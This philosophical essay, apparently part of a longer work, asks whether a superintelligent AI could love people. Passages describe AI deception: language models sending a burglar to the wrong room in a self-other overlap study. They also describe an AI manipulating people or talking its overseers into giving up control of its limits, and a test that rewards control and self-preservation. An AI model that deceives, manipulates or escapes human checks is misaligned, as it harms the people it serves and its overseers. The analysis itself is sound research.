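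Whether the model that needs less computation is also non-conscious depends on what consciousness is. If consciousness is a matter of processing information in the right way, a simulation that repeats every step in Tom's brain would probably be conscious, and a table of odds would not. If consciousness requires living tissue, no program on today's computers would be conscious, however detailed. Because philosophers haven't settled this, a careful test would have to reject many models that are probably harmless.

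### Making love the final goal

If understanding people doesn't lead an AI to care about them, its designers could try to build the care in. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Michael Prinzing proposes giving an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity before it becomes superintelligent. As its intelligence grew, it would better understand what love is and what love requires, and it would apply what it learned because it wanted to love people.

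Prinzing hopes to avoid what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves a goal as stated but not as intended. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains. An AI that loved them would see that this wasn't what they wanted from life. By "love" Prinzing means the affection between friends and family, together with compassion for people in need. He cites studies in which people from different cultures treated trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. In another study, by Hegi and Bergner, people found it "very contradictory" to say that someone loved a person without being invested in that person's well-being for its own sake.

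Prinzing considers the objection that an AI that loved a terrorist would help him kill his enemies. He answers that it would love the enemies equally. If your friend Abe wants to see your friend Bea ruined, your love for Bea removes any reason to help him, and if both insist that you take sides, you might have to withdraw from both. He also prefers his proposal to one of Yudkowsky's, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody has met these idealised people, but an AI can study real loving relationships, faulty as they are.

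The proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the designers supply the care and understanding only refines it. The difficulty is in the first stage, and Prinzing largely sets it aside by assuming that someone has already solved the problem of teaching an AI abstract concepts. Suppose the early AI's idea of love is "whatever makes people say that they feel loved". As it became more intelligent, it would see that this is not what people mean by love. But it would have no reason to correct its final goal, because it would judge any correction by that same goal. Instead, it would become extremely good at getting people to say that they felt loved. For its love to grow as Prinzing hopes, its designers have to make its goal whatever love really is while its understanding is still poor.

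Another worry is that a loving AI would overrule people for their own good. Prinzing replies that autonomy is part of well-being, so the AI would be strongly averse to imposing on them. But a large enough gain can outweigh an aversion, as it did for Irene. His better reply is that love has limits which no total of benefits can override. Someone who killed a healthy man for his organs, for example, could hardly claim to have loved him. Prinzing admits, though, that nobody can spell out the procedure by which people make loving decisions. An AI that learned it from human examples would find that people often lie out of affection, even though honesty is central to the concept of love. Most of its examples would also involve people of similar ability, and love between unequals may require something else.

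### Self-other overlap

Another proposal is to change how a model represents other people, in the hope that its behaviour will improve. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes its inspiration from neuroscience. The brain's responses to one's own distress and to another person's are more alike than usual in people who have done something extraordinarily altruistic, and less alike in people with psychopathic traits.

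The researchers, from the company AE Studio, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. For example, in one prompt the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself, and in the other Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts and measured the average squared difference in its internal activity at one layer. Then they adjusted the model's weights to reduce that difference. The training did not reward honest answers.

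To test the result, the researchers told the model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob, and that both of them wanted to steal an expensive item. The item was in one of two rooms, and the other room contained something cheap. Bob asked where the expensive item was, and the researchers counted sending him to the wrong room as deception. They trained each of three models five times and tested every version on 250 variations of the story.

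| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training | After training, in a new story about a treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The drop is large, and in the two bigger models, but not the smallest, it carried over to a story outside their training. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral, so Mistral's starting figure seems to depend on the version of the experiment. Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same for Mistral and fell by around 5% for the other two.

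Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simple agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. They then gave it overlap training, which included a term to preserve its skills. Afterward, it behaved much more like an agent with no incentive to deceive, although the reward for deception was still in place.

These results concern honesty, and even there their cause is uncertain. In *All of Cameron Berg's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, Cameron Berg asks Evan Hubinger of Anthropic why he finds the method too "syntactic". Hubinger answers that the model's activity on the word "you" may have nothing to do with how it represents itself. He suspects that the training mostly changed how the model handles particular words. A model that had learned to treat "Bob" like "yourself" when recommending a room would give the same answers as one that had come to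 identify with Bob.

It also isn't clear that representing someone as yourself is a way of caring about them. If Tom asks for coffee, an AI that cares about him should bring it to him rather than pour one for itself. If he wants to stay near his friends and the AI has no friends, it has to give weight to a wish it doesn't share. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that a model needs to tell itself apart from others, and aim to remove only the distinctions it can do without. In one check, they asked the models where Bob thought an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Two models still answered perfectly afterwards, and CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. A very capable AI would therefore keep the distinction it needs to deceive someone, because it needs the same distinction to help them.

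*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) looks in artificial networks for activity like that of mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. The paper concedes that nobody has yet established every step from such patterns to ethics. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) starts from the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. It describes overlap training as driven mainly by intuition, and points out that the method depends on finding the right representations of self and other.

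Kuhn and colleagues' system began as an agent that had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. It then watched a different agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random, and tried to explain what it saw by adjusting its own way of valuing and choosing. It learned to imitate the purposeful agent almost as well as that agent performed, so it had in effect worked out which of the two had a goal and what it was. Kuhn and colleagues call this task "purely epistemic". Their larger aim is an AI that combines the other agent's policy with its own and so has a propensity to care. That requires a further function to determine how much the other's goals count, which they leave to future work.

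## Love between minds of very unequal ability

Suppose an AI's designers succeed in making it care about people for their own sake. Whether this is love depends on what love requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Step 5 of the argument is that a mind can't love its pieces. To test this, we can ask under each account of love whether a superintelligence that knew exactly how Tom would respond to anything could still love him.

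### What love demands

Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that love is above all a disinterested concern for the beloved's good. The lover would not accept a similar person in exchange and can't simply decide to stop loving. He thought parents' love for small children came closest to a pure case. Being able to predict someone doesn't prevent this kind of love, and a mother who knows what frightens her baby can look after him better. But Irene could love Paul in Frankfurt's sense and still lie to him when she thought it best.

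Frankfurt's condition that love is for a particular person excludes some of the benevolence people hope for from an AI. The online essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* expresses hope for something like a nature-lover's feeling for a tree or ants. One reader replied that a mind with such a general love might replace humans with insects if it valued the number of individuals, or with more superintelligences if it valued cognitive ability. Someone who loved a particular person would not agree to replace that person for either reason.

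The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch wrote in 1959 that love is "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real". In her best-known example, a woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law noisy and childish, though she always behaves perfectly towards her. Later she suspects herself of snobbery, looks again, and finds her daughter-in-law spontaneous and youthful. Her behaviour doesn't change, and her predictions of what her daughter-in-law will do need not change either. Someone could therefore predict a person perfectly without giving them the attention that Murdoch calls love. A superintelligence whose predictions were never wrong would be at particular risk of this, because it would have fewer occasions to look again.

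In "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), J. David Velleman denies that love has to include wanting to help someone or be with them, since people can love a cranky grandfather whose company they can't stand. He thinks love is an awareness of a person's value that makes us lower our emotional defences. Always knowing what someone would do next wouldn't protect a superintelligence from being hurt by them, just as a father who knows that his daughter will die within the year is still fully exposed to that loss. Power would protect it much better, because it could steer that person away from anything that might distress it. Velleman's account also assumes that the lover has emotional defences to lower, which may not be true of an AI.

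Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that to love someone is to value one's relationship with them for its own sake, and to see it as a reason to care for them. A relationship needs a history, so a superintelligence that learned everything about Tom from records on the day they met would not love him yet, though it might already understand him better than his oldest friend. It could then build a history with him even if it foresaw every turn, as old couples enjoy conversations when both know how they will end. On Kolodny's view, though, the relationship also has to be worth valuing. If the superintelligence arranged everything Tom did in the relationship, he would hardly be taking part, and the relationship would be more like a novelist's with a favourite character.

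Jean-Paul Sartre was more interested in wanting to be loved. He wrote in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that a lover wants the other person to choose freely and keep choosing, so neither devotion produced mechanically nor loyalty to a promise is enough. Tristan and Isolde, he thought, become less interesting if a potion made them fall in love. Predictive understanding is most damaging to this wish to be freely chosen. A superintelligence that wanted Tom's love would know which words would win it, and using them would be like giving him the potion. It could instead choose its words for their accuracy, as an honest adviser would for Nadia, and let his feelings follow, but it would be giving up something it wanted and knew how to get. A mind that wanted nothing back from Tom would not have this problem. Sartre also thought that even love between equals fails in the end, so superior knowledge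 would make an existing difficulty worse.

### The king and the maiden

In *Philosophical Fragments* (1844), which he published under a pseudonym, Søren Kierkegaard considers how such a love would affect the weaker partner. He imagines a king who loves a humble maiden. Nobody would dare to oppose the marriage, but the king worries that she might never be confident enough to forget, as he wants to, that he is a king and she was a poor girl. If she couldn't, she might have been happier with a man of her own rank. The couple would have each other without understanding each other, which Kierkegaard considers a much deeper unhappiness than being apart.

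The king could raise her to his position, and she might be delighted, but he would know that she had mistaken a change of costume for equality. Kierkegaard thinks a deception is worst when the victim doesn't suspect it, so her delight would not comfort him. The king could instead appear at her cottage in all his splendour and let her forget herself in admiration. That might satisfy her too, but he wants to honour her rather than be worshipped.

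His remaining option is to go down to her level. He can put on a beggar's cloak, but if she fell in love with the beggar, she would love someone who didn't exist. The story is an analogy for God's love of human beings, and Kierkegaard says that it fails at this point, because his God becomes a servant instead of dressing up as one, and has to suffer hunger, desertion and death as a servant would. The descent is meant to make understanding possible, by letting the maiden speak frankly to someone who shares her position and is also the one who loves her.

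### Whether an AI could come down

A superintelligence's friendly manner would be a disguise, like the beggar's cloak. The AI could chat with Tom, hesitate, make small jokes and admit mistakes, all while calculating what he would say next.

The superintelligence could also really give up some of its abilities. Suppose it ran a much smaller version of itself that knew Tom only from talking to him and could lose an argument with him. The smaller version would not be pretending in their conversations. But the larger mind would still exist, and if it could listen and step in, the smaller one would only be its representative. If the larger mind could not listen or step in, Tom might have a friend, but it is doubtful that the superintelligence would have lowered itself to his level. It might just have introduced him to somebody else. To do what Kierkegaard's God does, it would have to give up its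 abilities altogether, and then it could not protect Tom from any other superintelligence.

The more able side can honestly give up part of its advantage if both sides know about it. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, which lets the stronger player try her hardest. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) includes handicaps like this in a catalogue of games that a superintelligence might play with people. It models these games on adults playing with children, experts with novices, and humans with animals. An adult who can play noughts and crosses perfectly may lose on purpose to keep a child interested. This is kind, but it is closer to a disguise than to an open handicap, because the child doesn't know about it.

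Isaksen and colleagues also imagine team games in which the stronger of two superintelligences has humans on its side as a handicap, and negotiations among a hundred people who each have an AI whispering advice. Play can bring very unequal partners together on terms that both accept. It is less clear why a superintelligence would want to play. According to one theory they cite, a game is fun only as long as the player learns from it, and they suggest that people might stay unpredictable enough to be worth studying. A mind that could already predict how everyone would respond would need another reason to play, such as the other players' enjoyment, as when a parent plays with a child.

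The model's main weakness is that the stronger side decides what counts as a game and when it stops. Isaksen and colleagues give the example of an adult tickling a child, who may suddenly stop enjoying it without the adult noticing. They worry that people who let an AI coax them into healthier habits through games could lose the ability to tell their own values from the ones the AI wanted them to have. In one of the "domination games" they list, superintelligences use people as game pieces against each other but don't dispose of them afterwards.

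### Parent and child

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He wanted it to still care about people once it was much smarter than they were. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes him as saying that a mother being controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he added in October 2026 that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

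The comparison has considerable merit. A baby gets his mother to come by crying, without understanding her at all, and she loves him although he can't argue with her or do anything for her. Hinton's remark about the instinct is also close to Frankfurt's view that lovers can't bring themselves to abandon those they love and don't want to be able to. WORLD's *AI is not your mom* objects that people must choose selflessness again and again. Frankfurt could reply that a mother who had to decide every morning whether to keep her child would love him less.

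Other critics doubt that anyone could build such an instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, TechCentral.ie reports. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points to research suggesting that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time. That research may help Hinton's case more than she intends, since an AI might be able to learn too.

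In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) used a tiny simulated world to study whether learned care can last. People in it get thirsty, and a "child" network can bring them water or earn reward from its own task. A "mother" network teaches the child to grade each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the people affected. Ignoring a request until it is too late gets 0.2.

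Multiplying the child's reward by this grade would stop protecting people once the reward for the child's own task was large enough. In a simplified version with a single choice, bringing water has a reward of 3 and a grade of 1, so it scores 3. Ignoring the request has a grade of 0.2, so it scores higher once the reward for the child's own task exceeds 15. Balogh's program instead removes every action graded below 0.5, if a better one is available, before the child compares rewards. With this veto, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, and the mathematical guarantee holds however large the reward for the child's own task is. The guarantee also depends on nobody tampering with the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it, as Hinton hopes it would.

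Even if an AI kept its maternal instinct, humans might never grow up as children do. A mother may overrule a toddler partly because she is preparing him for the day when she no longer can. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a slide from one of Hinton's talks, in which the AI wants people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". If that potential stayed limited, the AI would never have to stop overruling people. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, replied that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, would instead build in both empathy and subservience to humans, which keeps the affection but puts humans in charge.

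The blog post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, by a mother of two, argues that the instinct is powerful but doesn't last, and that some mothers who hold on to it too long disguise control as concern. She thinks humans are the parents in their relationship with AI, because they made the technology. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which people gradually give up control as the AI matures. It cites a comparison of today's narrow systems to small children, human-level AI to teenagers, and superintelligence to adults.

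Humanity would then be like the ageing parent of a very capable adult. This comparison is better than the one with infancy in one way, because an ageing father has run his own life for decades, and his daughter can follow wishes he expressed while he still understood his affairs. But she will probably have to take over more of his decisions every year.

### Owner and pet

Pets do not grow up, so they are a closer match for people who would always be weaker than the AI. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a "Shepherd Test" based on how humans treat animals. To pass, an AI has to care for weaker agents, control them, use them for its own purposes, and justify its behaviour morally. In their example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot, a toy robot and a simulated pet. It might free the cleaning robot when it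 gets stuck, and use the toy robot to block sunlight.

Affection and exploitation can exist side by side. A person may adore her dog and eat pork, so an AI's obvious fondness for some people would be poor evidence of how it would treat the rest.

The meaning of a pass is less clear. Bouneffouf and colleagues write in their introduction that an AI that passed would recognise the dangers of domesticating humans and avoid them. But their formal pass mark requires scores well above 0.5 for control, using weaker agents and self-preservation, along with only "bounded care", so an AI that refused to control or use anyone would fail. This might make sense if the test is meant to warn that an AI has become dangerous, but they also suggest using it to certify AI systems.

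Humans have also shaped what dogs want, breeding them over thousands of years to enjoy human company. A well-kept dog probably has no ambitions that its owner frustrates. People have many ambitions that an AI could frustrate, so an AI that loved them as an owner loves a dog would have a reason to encourage the wishes it could easily satisfy and let the others fade.

### Humans who work for ants

A mind that cared about people and respected their wishes might still be unable to help them on their own terms. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), Conitzer imagines humans devoted to ants and writes seven short "memoirs" by them, each following a different rule.

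| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks that the ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but are helpless when disease strikes |
| Whatever brings the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but act as before | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies still collapse |
| Give information only | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
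| Act only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They put other planets to work defending ants that can never leave Earth |
| What the ants would want if they understood | A divided council decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

Keeping to the ants' own ideas would leave them to die of a fungus that the humans could cure, but going further means the humans decide what is good for ants. The last rule may not avoid this problem. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want if they understood physics, because they would have to be very different creatures to understand it.

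The humans in these stories can't explain anything difficult to an ant, but people can understand much about decisions made by those who know more. Most patients couldn't describe how an antibiotic works, but they can understand that it kills what is making them ill, ask about side effects and refuse it. The analogy applies only to options that no explanation could make clear. Conitzer suspects that such options exist, and mentions that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. Still, people who can't picture a quantum state decide what to build with one. None of the memoirs is about a human who loves one particular ant, so they also leave out the kind of love that Frankfurt and Kolodny describe.

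### The kind master

Even if a superintelligence was kind and explained itself well, Philip Pettit's political philosophy would give people grounds for complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's permission. Pettit later gave the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and forbids her little except macaroons, but law and custom would let him forbid her almost anything.

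Pettit's objection does not rescue step 5, because Nora's husband may well love her. The objection implies that being loved is not enough. Her position would also be worse if he could predict her. People under someone's power have always studied his moods, flattered him and kept secrets from him, and none of that would work on a master who could read them perfectly.

Some philosophers think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any large group of neighbours could overpower one person if they all wanted to, so everyone depends to some extent on the goodwill of others. This is a fair objection to demanding that there be no domination at all. But a superintelligence, unlike the neighbours, would not have to organise itself first.

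The stronger side could also give up some of its power by binding itself. Pettit describes a man who hands a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses him a drink tonight, she is interfering on terms he set, and he can end the arrangement by giving notice. How firmly such a restriction binds depends on who can undo it. A superintelligence that wrote its own rules and ran the computers that enforced them could undo them at will. Other people would have to control the enforcement, and a mind that knew how each of them would respond might be able to talk them into giving up that control.

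Other superintelligences might enforce limits on how one of them treats people. In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich interstellar society, artificial Minds run the ships and habitats where people live. They can read human brains but consider it indecent. In *Excession* (1996), one ship does it anyway, and the others shun it and give it an obscene nickname. The taboo protects people quite well, but humans don't enforce it and couldn't restore it if the Minds lost interest.

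People might instead be free to leave, as a faction of the Culture does when the rest goes to war. The possibility of leaving restrains landlords and employers because tenants and workers can go to someone else. It would restrain a mind less if that mind could follow people anywhere, since they would be leaving with its permission. 21stcentech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”* quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "You can't fire your mother, thankfully." On Pettit's view, the proposal is wrong because people couldn't dismiss the AI.

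### An important part to play

The Culture's humans live for centuries in comfort, but Yudkowsky complained in "Amputation of Destiny" (2008) that the Minds do everything that matters, which leaves the humans without an important part in their own civilisation. In related posts, he argued for building a superintelligence that was not a person, partly to avoid creating someone whose moral claims people could not undo. Such a superintelligence would presumably be unable to love anyone.

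Another response is to raise human ability, which Conitzer sets aside in his argument. Kierkegaard's king is a warning of how this could go wrong. If a superintelligence designed Tom's improvements and knew how each would change him, it would in effect choose which future Tom would thank it for them. A reader of the blog post on maternal instinct makes a similar point about babies, who can't stop their parents from giving them new values by showing them the world. Parents are right to do this, but they don't know in detail who the child will become, and the child soon starts to push back. Tom would be better off if he could choose small steps himself and reverse any he regretted. But this would be slow, and he might never catch up with an AI that was improving too.

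Perhaps people don't need an important part in running the world. Most have never had one, and a woman who brings up her children and plays the cello with friends doesn't have a worse life because other people set interest rates. In Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind that runs his habitat whether it could write music as good as his. It says it could, but compares him to climbers who struggle up a mountain for days because they want to climb it, though they could have flown, and who find people at the top having a picnic after arriving by aircraft.

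This answer is good for music and mountains, but less convincing for work that people do mainly for its results. If a doctor spent ten years finding a cure that a Mind could have supplied in a morning, her patients would have gone without it for most of that time. Someone can also be content to have no influence over the galaxy and still want the final say about an operation on her own knee.
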